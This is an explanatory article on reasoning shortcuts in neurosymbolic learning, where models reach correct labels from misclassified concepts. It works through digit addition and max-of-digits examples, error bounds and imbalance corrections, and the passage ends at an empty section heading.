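# Reasoning shortcuts in neurosymbolic learning: correct answers from misclassified parts

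## What a reasoning shortcut is

A reasoning shortcut is a failure in which a neurosymbolic model reaches the correct answer after misclassifying parts of the input. Neurosymbolic models are machine-learning systems in which a neural network classifies the parts of an input and a fixed set of rules computes an answer from those classifications. For example, a model that learns to add two handwritten digits from examples that give only the sum can come to read every 4 as a 3 and every 5 as a 6. It still answers 9 for a picture of a 4 next to a 5, because 3 and 6 also add up to 9.

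Because the answer is right, checking answers doesn't reveal the error, but it can cause wrong answers when someone reuses the digit classifier. If the new task is to multiply the same two digits, the system computes 3 × 6 and returns 18 instead of 20. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) lists four attractions of neurosymbolic models: they handle complex raw inputs as well as ordinary networks do, their answers comply with the rules, their classifiers can be reused in other tasks, and people can trace an answer back to the parts it came from. A shortcut doesn't affect accuracy or compliance, but it undermines reuse and explanation, which depend on the network having classified the parts correctly. For example, a car that registers pedestrians as red lights is right to stop for them, but an explanation based on those classifications would be wrong.

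### Concepts, labels and rules

In digit addition, the input is a pair of images, usually from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A concept is a symbolic property of one part of the input, such as which digit the left image shows. The label is the answer to the whole task, and a rule states how the label depends on the concepts. Here the rule is that the label equals the sum of the two digits. The concept extractor is a neural network that maps images to concepts, normally by giving a probability to each of the ten digits. The model's inference layer then applies the rules to the concepts and outputs a label. People write the rules beforehand, so training adjusts only the extractor.

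Training data usually contain labels but no concepts, mainly because annotating concepts takes more work. A label covers a whole input, while concept annotation needs a separate judgement on each part. Researchers also saw the missing annotations as a chance to show what rules could do. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) trained a digit classifier using only pairs of images and their sums. They described its output as a latent representation, meaning an internal quantity with no target in the data, and expected to reuse the network "for arbitrary tasks involving digits".

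That expectation holds only if the rules force the network to learn the right concepts. According to Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, most people in the field assumed that the rules do this, and attributed exceptions to artefacts of learning. The symbol names in logic programs encourage this assumption. A programmer who names a symbol "left digit is 4" expects it to be true exactly when the left digit is a 4, but the name has no influence on training. A network that receives both images at once may well use the ten symbols for the left digit to record the right digit, and vice versa, without changing any of the sums.

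### How a label gets its probability

A concept extractor seldom commits itself to a single digit, so the inference layer has to work with probabilities. It considers every combination of concepts, keeps those that the rules allow for a given label, and adds up their probabilities. If x is the input, c a combination of concepts and y a label, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c that the rules allow together with y.

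Three combinations give a sum of 2: (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Suppose the extractor gives the left image a probability of 0.1 of being a 0, 0.7 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 2, and gives the right image 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for the same digits. If it treats the two images independently, the probability that the sum is 2 is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.54. (Some rules leave several labels open for one combination. DeepProbLog then divides that combination's probability equally among them. Two digits have only one sum, so the question does not arise in addition.)

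Training adjusts the extractor to raise the logarithm of this probability for the correct label, averaged over the training examples. Ten combinations give a sum of 9, from (0, 9) to (9, 0), and the formula weights them equally. An extractor that puts all its probability on (3, 6) gives the label 9 a probability of 1, and so does one that puts it all on (4, 5). Both already have the highest possible score on that example, so training on it does not favor either one.

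Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) proved in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* that a model reaches the highest possible likelihood if and only if, for each training example, it gives probability only to combinations of concepts that satisfy the rules for that example's label. The correct concepts meet this condition, but others may meet it too. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) therefore defined a reasoning shortcut as an assignment of concepts that reaches the maximum likelihood on the training set but differs from the true assignment.

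A training set of two examples can show a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a 4 and a 5 have the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 have the label 5. An extractor that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right and every digit wrong. Such a function from true concepts to predicted concepts is called a concept remapping, and for a correct extractor it is the identity. Adding an example with two 4s and the label 8 would rule out this remapping, since 3 + 3 is 6. Whether a shortcut remains possible therefore depends on which combinations occur in the training data (their support), and full digit addition is much less prone to shortcuts than this small example.

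The remapping just described is also deterministic, because it sends each true combination to exactly one predicted combination. A flexible enough extractor can instead spread its probability over several combinations that all fit the label, which gives a non-deterministic shortcut.

### Four families of models

Research on shortcuts has concentrated on four families of neurosymbolic models. They differ mainly in where they use the rules.

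DeepProbLog is the best-known model based on probabilistic logic. Manhaeve and colleagues built it on ProbLog, a language in which logical facts carry probabilities, and used a neural network to supply some of those probabilities. For each question, the system gathers the relevant rules, rewrites them as one logical formula and compiles the formula into a circuit that multiplies probabilities at each "and" and adds them at each "or". The circuit computes the sum given above, often without going through every combination, and provides the gradients for training the network. DeepProbLog uses the rules both in training and at test time, and gives zero probability to any label that contradicts them.

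Semantic Loss turns the rules into a penalty. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define the penalty as proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability that a random draw from the network's outputs satisfies the constraint. Training adds the weighted penalty to an ordinary loss. They first used it to learn from few annotations. With 100 labelled MNIST images and the constraint that each image belongs to exactly one class, accuracy rose from 78.5% for the plain network to 98.4%. In work on shortcuts, the network outputs both concepts and a label, and is penalized for concepts that do not fit the true label. At test time, the network predicts the label directly without using the rules, so its label for a new input may contradict its concepts.

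Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Arithmetic operations replace "and", "or" and "not". "And" is usually replaced by multiplication, so two statements that are true to degrees 0.9 and 0.8 are jointly true to degree 0.72. Training pushes the degree to which the rules hold towards 1. At test time the model takes the most probable concepts and picks the label that best satisfies the rules. One drawback is that logically equivalent ways of writing a rule can lead to different training objectives.

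Abductive Learning runs the rules backwards during training. It starts from the correct label, searches for a combination of concepts that would produce that label and is as close as possible to the extractor's prediction, and then trains the extractor on that combination as if a person had annotated it. If the extractor reads a pair as (4, 6) and the label is 9, then (4, 5) and (3, 6) each change one digit by one, so the choice between them depends only on the distance measure or on chance. At test time the model predicts concepts and applies the rules forwards. The rules need not be differentiable, because no gradient passes through them.

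Despite these differences, the four families have the same deterministic shortcuts, because a deterministic shortcut passes no uncertainty to the inference layer. If the extractor reads a 4 and a 5 as (3, 6) with full confidence, DeepProbLog gives the label 9 a probability of 1, and the Semantic Loss is the negative logarithm of 1, which is zero. The fuzzy operators of Logic Tensor Networks agree with ordinary logic at 0 and 1, so the rule is fully satisfied. Abductive Learning trains the extractor to keep predicting (3, 6), because that is already the nearest admissible combination. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues state as a theorem that the number of deterministic shortcuts does not depend on the inference layer.

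The four families can differ in how likely they are to end up in a given shortcut. While the extractor is still uncertain, they combine its probabilities differently, so their gradients differ. Logic Tensor Networks and Abductive Learning, for instance, get stuck more easily in poor local solutions. The families also differ on mixtures, since a spread of probability that is optimal under fuzzy logic may not be optimal under probabilistic logic. However, the theorem implies that merely exchanging one of these inference layers for another cannot get rid of deterministic shortcuts.

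### Two kinds of error

Because a model can be right about the label and wrong about the concepts, its error needs two measures. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, define them for inputs with M parts and one classifier f that processes each part separately. The partial risk is the probability that the label computed from the predicted concepts is wrong. The classification risk is the probability that the classifier gets a single part wrong. With g for the rule that maps concepts to a label, these are

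partial risk = P( g(f(x₁), …, f(x_M)) ≠ y )

classification risk = P( f(x) ≠ c ),

where c is now the true concept of the single part x. Both are averages of a zero-one loss, which charges 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so both lie between 0 and 1. In addition the partial risk is simply the probability of a wrong sum. Training data without concept annotations allow an estimate of the partial risk only, although the classification risk is what matters to anyone who wants to reuse the classifier. On the two-example training set above, the shortcut has a partial risk of 0 and a classification risk of 1, the worst value there is.

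Some papers measure the same two errors with a logarithmic loss and call them label risk and concept risk. The label risk is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label, and the concept risk is the same quantity for the true concepts. The choice of loss matters when comparing results, because a zero-one risk cannot exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic concept risk grows without limit as the model becomes more certain of wrong concepts, even while the label risk stays at zero.

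### How it differs from other failures

A reasoning shortcut can arise even when the labels and the rule are correct. In the example of the 4 and the 5, the labels are clean and the rule is ordinary addition. A model can also learn bad concepts from noisy labels, which train it to give wrong answers, or from a faulty rule, which forces it to distort the concepts to reach the right answers.

Reasoning shortcuts differ from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but worse on fresh ones from the same source, and more data usually help. A model with a shortcut can do equally well on fresh examples, because the wrong concepts still produce the right labels. More examples of the same kind do not help. The likelihood results hold even for an infinite amount of data, and in the experiments of *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues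 found shortcuts with large, unbiased training sets.

A network can learn a shortcut even when the data have no gap like the one in the example with two pairs of digits. Marconato, Teso and Passerini tested a task in which the label indicates whether the number of ones among three bits is odd or even. Their data had no noise and covered all eight combinations, and the network received the bits themselves instead of images, so perception posed no difficulty. It still learned a shortcut, predicting the labels optimally but assigning wrong values to the bits. Each label is compatible with four combinations, which can't be distinguished from labels alone, however much data there is.

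A model need not learn a shortcut wherever one exists, because the correct concepts are also an optimum and training may find them. Marconato and colleagues concede in their overview that it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications. Shortcuts are often reported on research benchmarks, though.

### A short history

The overview traces early observations of the problem to the 2018 DeepProbLog paper and to work by Chang and colleagues in 2020 and Topan and colleagues in 2021. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* introduced the term "reasoning shortcut" in early 2023. It studied models that learn a series of tasks and carry their concepts from one to the next, where wrong concepts soon do harm. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* followed in March and linked the failure to the optima of the training loss. Later that year, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*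 gave the formal definition and traced shortcuts to four factors: the rules, the training data, the training objective and the architecture of the extractor. Also in 2023, Wang and colleagues reached the same problem through the theory of weak supervision, by asking when a low partial risk guarantees a low classification risk.

The overview, which brought these lines of work together, first appeared in October 2025 and was revised in August 2026. By then, *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) had recast the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, which involves finding all assignments of values that meet a list of conditions. In this framework, two shortcuts count as the same failure if they differ only by a relabelling of the concept values that preserves the rules. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value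 Symmetries* (August 2026) builds on this framework.

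## The larger of two digits: a worked example

Suppose a network receives two MNIST images, and the label is the larger of the two digits. A 3 next to a 7 has the label 7, and so does a 7 next to another 7. As in digit addition, training supplies only the label. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2024) use this task as their running example in *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning*. The title refers to training on groups of inputs whose label fits several combinations of concepts. They also use the task to explain reasoning shortcuts, in which a classifier may be good at returning the maximum but poor at recognizing digits.

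The task is small enough to calculate exactly how much the rates of the two kinds of error can differ. If the digits are independent and uniform, each of the 100 ordered pairs has a probability of 1%. The error rates and pair counts below are calculated from these 100 pairs and are not published results.

The maximum is m for 2m + 1 pairs of digits: m on the left with one of the m smaller digits on the right, the same pairs in reverse, and (m, m). The label 0 therefore fits only (0, 0), while the label 9 fits 19 pairs.

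### One classifier for both images

A shared extractor applies one network to each image separately, so it classifies a digit the same way in either position. Suppose it classifies every 0 as a 1 and gets all other digits right. It then classifies (0, 7) as (1, 7), and the maximum is still 7. The maximum is also unchanged when 0 is paired with any other digit from 1 to 9, because a 1 can't exceed that digit. The model is wrong only on (0, 0), where it outputs 1 instead of 0. The partial risk is 1%, but the classification risk is 10%.

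An extractor that swaps 0 and 1 does slightly worse on both measures, with a partial risk of 2% and a classification risk of 20%. It gets the maximum wrong for (0, 0) and (1, 1), but right for (0, 1), which it reads as (1, 0).

The gap is narrower when the network misreads only some of the zeros. Suppose it reads a fraction q of them as 1, independently for each image. One misread 0 is enough to spoil the answer for (0, 0), so the model gets that pair right only with probability (1 − q)². This gives

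partial risk = (1 − (1 − q)²) / 100 = (2q − q²) / 100

classification risk = q / 10.

If the network misreads a tenth of the zeros, the partial risk is 0.19% and the classification risk is 1%. The classification risk is about five times the partial risk when misreadings are rare and ten times when the network misreads every zero.

Strictly speaking, none of these errors is a reasoning shortcut, because each produces a few wrong labels. If all 100 pairs occur in training, a shared extractor has no shortcut, because the pair (c, c) has the label c and the extractor can get that label right only by reading c correctly. The maximum therefore meets the condition under which, as Wang and colleagues proved in 2023, the classification risk vanishes along with the partial risk. Their 2024 paper uses "reasoning shortcut" more loosely, for any classifier with a small partial risk and a high classification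 risk.

### Missing pairs

True shortcuts appear when the training data lack the pairs that would rule them out. Suppose that every training pair contains at least one digit of 5 or more, which leaves 75 of the 100 pairs. The digits from 0 to 4 then never determine the label, because each is always paired with a larger digit. A shared extractor can apply any of the 120 permutations of these five digits and still have a partial risk of zero, although only one permutation is correct.

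The extractor can also read different digits as the same value. It can read each of the five small digits as any value from 0 to 5 without changing a label, so there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible remappings, including the correct one. It must still read the digits from 5 to 9 correctly to get the labels right, because the data still contains pairs such as (5, 5).

An extractor could read 0 as 1, 1 as 2, 2 as 3, 3 as 4 and 4 as 0. It would then answer every question on the 75 training pairs correctly while misreading a third of the images. On all 100 pairs, it would get 23 wrong, because only (3, 4) and (4, 3) come out right among the 25 pairs with two small digits. The 2023 guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the two digits are independent, whereas in the training pairs a small digit on one side implies a large one on the other.

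### A network that sees both images at once

A joint extractor receives both images together, so its label for one can depend on the other. It can have shortcuts even when all 100 pairs occur in training. The simplest shortcut, as in addition, is to return the two digits in the wrong order. The partial risk is then zero, but both digits are wrong whenever they differ, which is in 90 of the 100 pairs, so the classification risk is 90%.

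The number of such remappings is enormous. A joint extractor can send each of the 2m + 1 pairs with the label m to any pair with the same label, and it can make this choice separately for each pair. For the label 1 there are three pairs with three choices each, or 3³ = 27 possibilities. In general there are (2m + 1)^(2m + 1), in line with the counting rule that Marconato and colleagues give in their overview. Multiplying over all ten labels gives

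1¹ × 3³ × 5⁵ × … × 19¹⁹ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰⁸

deterministic remappings that preserve every label. All but one of them are shortcuts. The worst get 94.5% of the digits wrong. They can't reach 100%, because a pair such as (7, 7) needs at least one 7 in the prediction to keep its label, and (0, 0) has to stay as it is.

With a shared extractor trained on the same 100 pairs, only the correct remapping remains. So for this task, it matters a great deal whether the network sees the images separately or together. However, sharing the network doesn't make all digits equally easy to learn.

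### Why the small digits suffer most

The label 0 appears in 1% of pairs and the label 9 in 19%. A training set of 3,000 pairs would contain about 30 examples with the label 0 and 570 with the label 9, even though the images show zeros and nines equally often.

The training objective makes this worse. Let F₁(k) be the probability the extractor gives to the left digit being at most k, and F₂(k) the same for the right digit. If the extractor treats the images independently, the probability of the label m is

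p(m) = F₁(m) F₂(m) − F₁(m − 1) F₂(m − 1).

The larger digit is m when both digits are at most m but not both below m. Suppose the left digit is a 0 and the right digit is a 7, which the extractor already recognizes with certainty. The formula then reduces to F₁(7), the probability that the left digit is at most 7. Training raises this probability but does not distinguish among the eight values from 0 to 7. If the left digit is a 9 instead, the label is 9 and the formula reduces to the probability that the left digit is exactly 9, which gives a much clearer training signal. A 0 gets an equally clear signal only when it appears next to another 0.

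Wang and colleagues observed this effect when they trained a digit classifier on pairs of digits and plotted its accuracy on each digit after 20, 40 and 100 passes through the data. The digit 0 was the hardest to learn. All digits were equally common, so the imbalance in accuracy came from the rule. Earlier work on class imbalance had looked for the cause in training data where some classes are much rarer than others.

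The order changes if the labels, rather than the digits, are uniformly distributed. The digit 0 must then have a frequency of √0.1, or about 32%, for the label 0 to appear in 10% of pairs, while the frequency of 9 drops to about 5%. Wang and colleagues find that 0 is the easiest digit in this case. A label of 0 means that both digits are 0, whereas a label of 9 means only that at least one digit is a 9.

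### An error bound for each digit

Wang and colleagues bound how many images of a given digit a classifier could misread at a given partial risk. They describe the classifier by a table with one row for each true digit and one column for each predicted digit. Each entry is the probability that the classifier reads the row's digit as the column's digit. The chance of reading the pair (i, j) as (i′, j′) is the product of two entries. The partial risk is the sum of these products over all misreadings that change the label, weighted by how often each true pair occurs. The bound for a digit is the largest error on that digit among all tables with the given partial risk.

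Wang and colleagues solved this problem numerically. For 0 and 9 it can also be solved by hand, and the following figures come from that calculation, not from the paper. With uniform digits, misreading a fraction q of the zeros gives a partial risk of at least (2q − q²)/100, as above, so at a partial risk of 1% every 0 may be wrong. Each of the 18 pairs with a single 9 fails if the classifier misreads that 9, and (9, 9) fails only if it misreads both, so misreading a fraction q of the nines gives a partial risk of at least (18q + q²)/100. At a partial risk of 1%, no more than 5.5% of the nines can be wrong. With uniform labels, the corresponding limits are 5.1% for the zeros and 10.2% for the nines, which agrees with the reversal that Wang and colleagues report.

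In practice the true partial risk is unknown, so the bounds use the error rate on the training labels plus a margin that shrinks as the number of examples grows. They also apply to rules that violate the condition from 2023, and they are tighter than the earlier bound on the overall classification risk. However, they assume that the images in a group are independent and that the chance of misreading an image depends only on its class. The second assumption is a simplification, because real classifiers make more mistakes on untidy handwriting.

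A bound of this kind describes the worst classifier that is consistent with the labels, and training may well find a better one. *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) notes this limit for exclusive-or, where the bound permits a relabelling that is wrong on every class but doesn't predict that training will produce it. For the maximum, at least, the same digit is hardest by both the bounds and the observed accuracies.

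### Correcting the imbalance

Standard remedies for class imbalance use the frequency of each class. Here the classes are hidden, so Wang and colleagues first estimate their frequencies from the labels. Let r₀ be the frequency of the digit 0, r₁ the frequency of the digit 1, and so on. The label 0 has frequency r₀², the label 1 has frequency r₁² + 2r₀r₁, and the other labels follow the same pattern. If 4% of the pairs have the label 0, then 20% of the digits are zeros. Observed label frequencies are noisy and may not fit the equations exactly, so they look for the digit frequencies that make the observed labels most likely.

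With enough data the estimate converges to the true frequencies, provided that different digit frequencies always lead to different label frequencies. This holds for the maximum, but not for every rule. Wang and colleagues construct a counterexample with four bits, where the label is 1 if the number of ones is 1, 2 or 4. By direct calculation, the label 1 is equally common when half of the bits are ones and when about 30% are, so we can't tell from the labels which of the two is true.

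The training-time correction uses the estimated frequencies to choose a target digit for each image, then trains the classifier on these targets. For each batch, it solves a linear program to find the targets closest to the classifier's current predictions that meet two conditions. The targets for each pair of images must fit the pair's label, so a pair labeled 1 can only become (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1). Each digit must also appear across the batch about as often as estimated.

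This can help with the extractor that reads every 0 as a 1. That extractor predicts no 0s and twice as many 1s as it should, so the linear program has to relabel some of the predicted 1s as 0s. It relabels the images for which the change worsens its objective least. If images of 0 get even slightly higher scores for 0 than images of 1 do, the new targets move the classifier toward the correct labels.

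The test-time correction, CAROT, adjusts the trained network's scores on a batch of test images without changing the network. It keeps the new scores close to the old ones while bringing the overall share of each digit closer to the estimate. One parameter controls how closely the shares must match the estimate, because the estimate may be wrong or the digit frequencies may differ in the test images. Choosing the parameters requires some held-out pairs with their labels, but no annotated digits.

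Neither correction can detect a swap of two equally common digits. If 0 and 1 each make up 10% of the images, swapping them leaves both shares at 10%. The corrections also fail to detect the permutations that become possible when small pairs are missing, or a joint extractor that returns the digits in the wrong order. They address uneven learning, and can remove a shortcut only if it changes how often the model predicts some digit.

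### Results on maximum tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the corrections on groups of three, four and five MNIST digits, with 3,000 training examples for each task. The baseline was Scallop, a neurosymbolic engine that they trained with the semantic loss. The table gives the accuracy on single digits in percent, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs with balanced digits.

| Method | Three digits | Four digits | Five digits |
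|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss alone | 84.15 ± 11.92 | 73.82 ± 2.36 | 59.88 ± 5.58 |
| With CAROT at test time | 84.57 ± 11.50 | 73.08 ± 3.10 | 60.26 ± 5.20 |
| With the linear program in training | 96.09 ± 0.41 | 78.34 ± 4.80 | 59.91 ± 6.63 |
| With both | 96.13 ± 0.38 | 80.78 ± 2.36 | 59.71 ± 6.35 |

The linear program helps most with three digits, where it raises accuracy by 12 points and nearly eliminates the variation between runs. With five digits it makes no difference. A likely reason is that the data then contain hardly any information about small digits. The label 0 has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and only about 94 of the 3,000 examples would have a label below 5. Meanwhile 41% of the examples have the label 9, which fits 40,951 combinations. (Apart from the probability of the label 0, these figures are again plain arithmetic.)

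Part of the low accuracy may also come from a computational shortcut. Going through all combinations required too much computation, so in these tasks the authors trained only on the combination to which the classifier currently assigned the highest probability among those that fit the label. If the classifier starts with a wrong reading, training can keep reinforcing it. The authors suggest this as one reason for errors early in training.

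They also made some digits rarer than others in both the training and test data. With three digits and mild skew, the linear program raised accuracy from 55.48% to 78.56%. This 23-point gain is hard to interpret because the baseline's standard deviation was also 23 points. The published version, *Imbalances in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Tsamoura, Wang and Roth, 2025), claims improvements of up to 14%.

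Results vary less on a task with photographs. Each example consists of two pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images of animals and vehicles, and the label is the narrowest category that covers both. A cat and a dog have the label "home land animal", for example, while a cat and a truck have only "entity". On balanced data, the linear program raised accuracy from 69.82% to 80.23%, with standard deviations below one point. RECORDS, an existing correction designed for single images with several candidate labels, does not account for how the label relates the two pictures, and it lowered accuracy to 48.71%.

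Better frequency estimates did not always produce better classifiers. On the three-digit task with the strongest skew, the linear program reached 72.23% with frequencies estimated from the labels, but 77.16% with a cruder running average of the network's own predictions. CAROT was less dependable than the linear program. On the photographs, it raised one model's accuracy from 70.29% to 80.71% and lowered another's from 81.27% to 76.38%. When Wang and colleagues gave it 500 random sets of digit frequencies on the three-digit task, a small change in the frequencies could lower accuracy by more than 10%. But CAROT takes less computation to run, and it works on an already trained classifier.

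## When a low partial risk guarantees correct parts

If a shared extractor gets the larger of two digits right on all 100 pairs, it must also read every digit correctly. In 2023, Wang and colleagues proved that many other rules have this property, and that a small error on the labels then leaves room for only a small error on the parts. A year later, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, proved what looks like the opposite: a model can predict every label correctly and still have an unlimited error on the concepts. Both theorems apply to the larger of two digits. They are compatible because they assume different extractors. (The figures for this task are again direct calculations, not published results.)

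### M-unambiguity and the bound

The 2023 result assumes that the M parts of an input are independent draws from one distribution and that the same classifier processes all of them. The rule must also be M-unambiguous, meaning that M copies of one concept value never give the same label as M copies of another. For two digits, the larger digit, the sum and the product all meet this condition, because two copies of c give the labels c, 2c and c², respectively. Exclusive-or does not, because two 0s and two 1s both give 0.

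Let p_ij be the probability that a part belongs to class i and the classifier reads it as j. Adding up p_ij over all i ≠ j gives the classification risk. Because the parts are independent, the probability that all M of them belong to class i and the classifier reads all of them as j is p_ij^M. The true label then comes from M copies of i and the predicted label from M copies of j, so the prediction is wrong. No two of these events can happen at once, which gives

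partial risk ≥ Σ p_ij^M, summed over all i ≠ j.

With c classes there are c(c − 1) ways to misread a part. For a given classification risk, the sum is smallest when all of them are equally likely. Therefore

partial risk ≥ (classification risk)^M / (c(c − 1))^(M − 1)

classification risk ≤ ( (c(c − 1))^(M − 1) × partial risk )^(1/M).

For two digits, M is 2 and c is 10, so the classification risk is at most √(90 × partial risk), or about 0.95 when the partial risk is 1%. The proof by Wang and colleagues contains the same constant, but they then round c(c − 1) up to c². This changes 90 to 100 and raises the bound at 1% partial risk to exactly 1, which every classifier meets because the classification risk cannot exceed 1.

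### What a weak bound means

The errors worked out earlier for this task are far smaller than the bound. They are 10% at a partial risk of 1%, and 20% at 2%, where the bound already exceeds 1. The bound is loose partly because the proof spreads the errors evenly over all 90 misreadings. A classifier with such errors and a classification risk of 95% would be guessing almost at random, and would get the larger digit wrong in more than 85% of pairs instead of 1%. The proof also counts only pairs in which both images show the same digit, so it leaves out pairs such as (9, 3), where misreading the 9 is enough to change the label.

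The square root itself is necessary, though. Suppose zeros make up a share r of the images and the classifier classifies all of them as 1. Then only the pair (0, 0) gets a wrong label, so the partial risk is r² and the classification risk is r. If 1% of the images are zeros, the classifier misclassifies one image in 100 but gets only one label in 10,000 wrong.

Like the bounds for individual digits, 0.95 is a worst-case bound and doesn't predict what training will find. The theorem holds for every distribution of digits, but its guarantee is useful only at very low partial risks. To ensure a classification risk of at most 5%, the partial risk would have to be below 0.003%, or about one wrong label in 36,000 pairs.

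### How many examples the guarantee needs

Nobody can measure the partial risk exactly, so Wang and colleagues also ask how many training examples are enough. They assume that some classifier in the family under consideration makes no label errors, and that training finds one that fits every training label. With probability at least 1 − δ, its classification risk is then below ε if the number of examples is at least

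C₀ × c^(2M − 2) / ε^M × [ d log(6cMd) log(c^(2M − 2) / ε^M) + log(1/δ) ].

Here C₀ is a fixed constant and d is the Natarajan dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is when there are more than two classes. The factor 1/ε^M has the largest effect. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many examples for pairs of digits and about 32 times as many for groups of five. For a classification risk of 10%, the factor c^(2M − 2)/ε^M is 10,000 for two digits, 10 million for three and 10 billion for four.

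Some rules need far fewer examples. Wang and colleagues call a rule 1-unambiguous if there is a position where changing the concept always changes the label. The sum qualifies, but the larger of two digits doesn't, since changing a 3 to a 4 next to a 7 has no effect. Let R be the classification risk. With probability R(1 − R)^(M − 1), the classifier misreads the part in that position and reads all the others correctly, which makes the label wrong. The partial risk is therefore at least R(1 − R)^(M − 1), which is close to R when R is small. This bound also allows the partial risk to be low when R is close to 1, so the rule has to be M-unambiguous as well. For rules that meet both conditions, the number of examples grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε^M, although for pairs of digits the proof requires ε to be at most 1/1,600.

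These are worst-case figures, and trained classifiers can do much better. When Wang and colleagues trained digit classifiers on weighted sums with known weights, digit accuracy exceeded 98% even with ten digits in each sum.

In practice, networks train on a logarithmic loss, often computed over only the k most probable combinations that fit the label. Wang and colleagues relate this loss to the partial risk. If the model's most probable combination gives the wrong label, every combination that fits the label is at most as probable, so the k best of them have a total probability of at most k/(k + 1). The partial risk is therefore at most k + 1 times the average loss. Their full error bound for this training also requires 1-unambiguity, so it does not cover the task of predicting the larger of two digits.

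### When the condition fails

If a rule isn't M-unambiguous, a classifier can have a partial risk of 0 and a classification risk of 1. Wang and colleagues prove this with a data set in which every part is the same image. If M copies of some wrong class give the same label as M copies of the right one, a classifier that assigns the image to that wrong class predicts every label correctly while misclassifying every part.

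M-unambiguity is thus necessary only for a guarantee that covers every possible distribution. Suppose, for example, that the label is the left digit minus the right digit. Every pair of equal digits then has the label 0, so the rule violates the condition as badly as possible. But if all 100 pairs occur, the labels still determine every digit. A shared extractor that fits the labels must preserve every difference, so it can only shift all digits by the same amount, and any nonzero shift would move some digit outside the range from 0 to 9.

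When different networks read different parts, the guarantee requires a further assumption. Suppose one network reads the left digit, which is always 1, and another reads the right digit, which is always 7. The networks can return 7 and 1, and the sum is still 8. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no network is wrong all the time, which a small number of annotated parts can ensure. The rule's label must also change whenever all the parts read by one network change together from one value to another. In a task with two digits and an operator sign, 2 + 2 = 2 × 2 violates this condition, but the condition holds if the digits are restricted to the range from 3 to 9.

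### Zero label risk with unlimited concept risk

Yang and colleagues drop the assumption of a shared extractor and allow any function from whole inputs to probabilities over combinations of concepts. To measure how informative the rules are, they first define the knowledge complexity D as the average number of combinations that conflict with the label of a training example. With C possible combinations, D can't exceed C − 1, because the true combination never conflicts with the label.

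For the larger of two digits there are 100 combinations. The label m fits 2m + 1 of them and occurs in (2m + 1)% of pairs, so

D = 100 − (1² + 3² + 5² + … + 19²)/100 = 100 − 13.3 = 86.7.

The maximum would be 99, with exactly one pair for each label. Digit addition comes closer, with a complexity of 93.3 for uniform digits.

Yang and colleagues then define the shortcut risk as the concept risk minus the label risk on the training set, both with logarithmic loss. They prove that if D is below C − 1, some extractor has zero label risk but infinite shortcut risk.

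The proof is short. If D is below C − 1, then some inputs have labels that fit at least two combinations, and these inputs have a positive probability. On each of them, let the extractor give a probability of 1 to a combination that fits the label but is wrong, and let it read all other inputs correctly. Every label then gets a probability of 1, so the label risk is zero. On the chosen inputs the true combination gets a probability of 0, whose negative logarithm is infinite. The average is then infinite too, however rare these inputs are. (The published proof has the extractor misread every input. That is impossible for the larger of two digits, since only (0, 0) has the label 0, but the theorem doesn't need it.)

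The concept risk can be large even if the extractor isn't completely certain. Suppose that on the 99 pairs other than (0, 0) it gives the true pair a probability of one in a million and puts the rest on another pair with the same label. The label risk is zero, while the concept risk is 13.7. If the probability is one in a trillion, the concept risk is 27.4. In both cases, a zero-one loss would count 99% of pairs as having at least one wrong digit.

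The theorem applies whenever there is any ambiguity, so it applies equally to a complexity of 86.7 and one of 98.99. You also can't tell from the complexity whether a shared extractor has shortcuts. When every training pair contains a digit of 5 or more, the complexity falls only from 86.7 to 84.5, but the number of digit permutations that preserve every label rises from one to 120.

### Smoothing and pretraining

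To get a finite bound, Yang and colleagues restrict the extractor. One restriction models label smoothing, a training technique that replaces a target of 100% for one class with a softer target. It requires that for every input, the most probable combination is at most η times as probable as the least probable. The expected shortcut risk is then at most

½ ln(C − D) + ½ ln C + ln η.

For the larger of two digits and η = 10, this is 5.9. The bound falls as the knowledge complexity rises. A version for finite training sets adds terms that depend on the number of examples and the flexibility of the extractor.

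With η = 10, the restriction keeps the probability of any pair of digits at or below 9.2%, even if the extractor has read the pair correctly. Allowing 90% would require an η of 891, which raises the bound to 10.4. At that η, the extractor could also give 90% to a wrong pair. Smoothing therefore limits the penalty for confident mistakes, but the theorem doesn't show that it prevents them. Yang and colleagues do report that label smoothing improved Abductive Learning in their experiments, especially when the knowledge complexity was high.

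Their other restriction models pretraining and requires that no wrong combination gets a probability above ε. With 100 combinations and an ε below 1%, the true combination is always the most probable, so the assumption alone excludes confident shortcuts, without using the rules. The resulting bound is also loose. For the larger of two digits, it is 1.29 even at ε = 0, where the concept risk is zero.

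### Abductive Learning as a remedy

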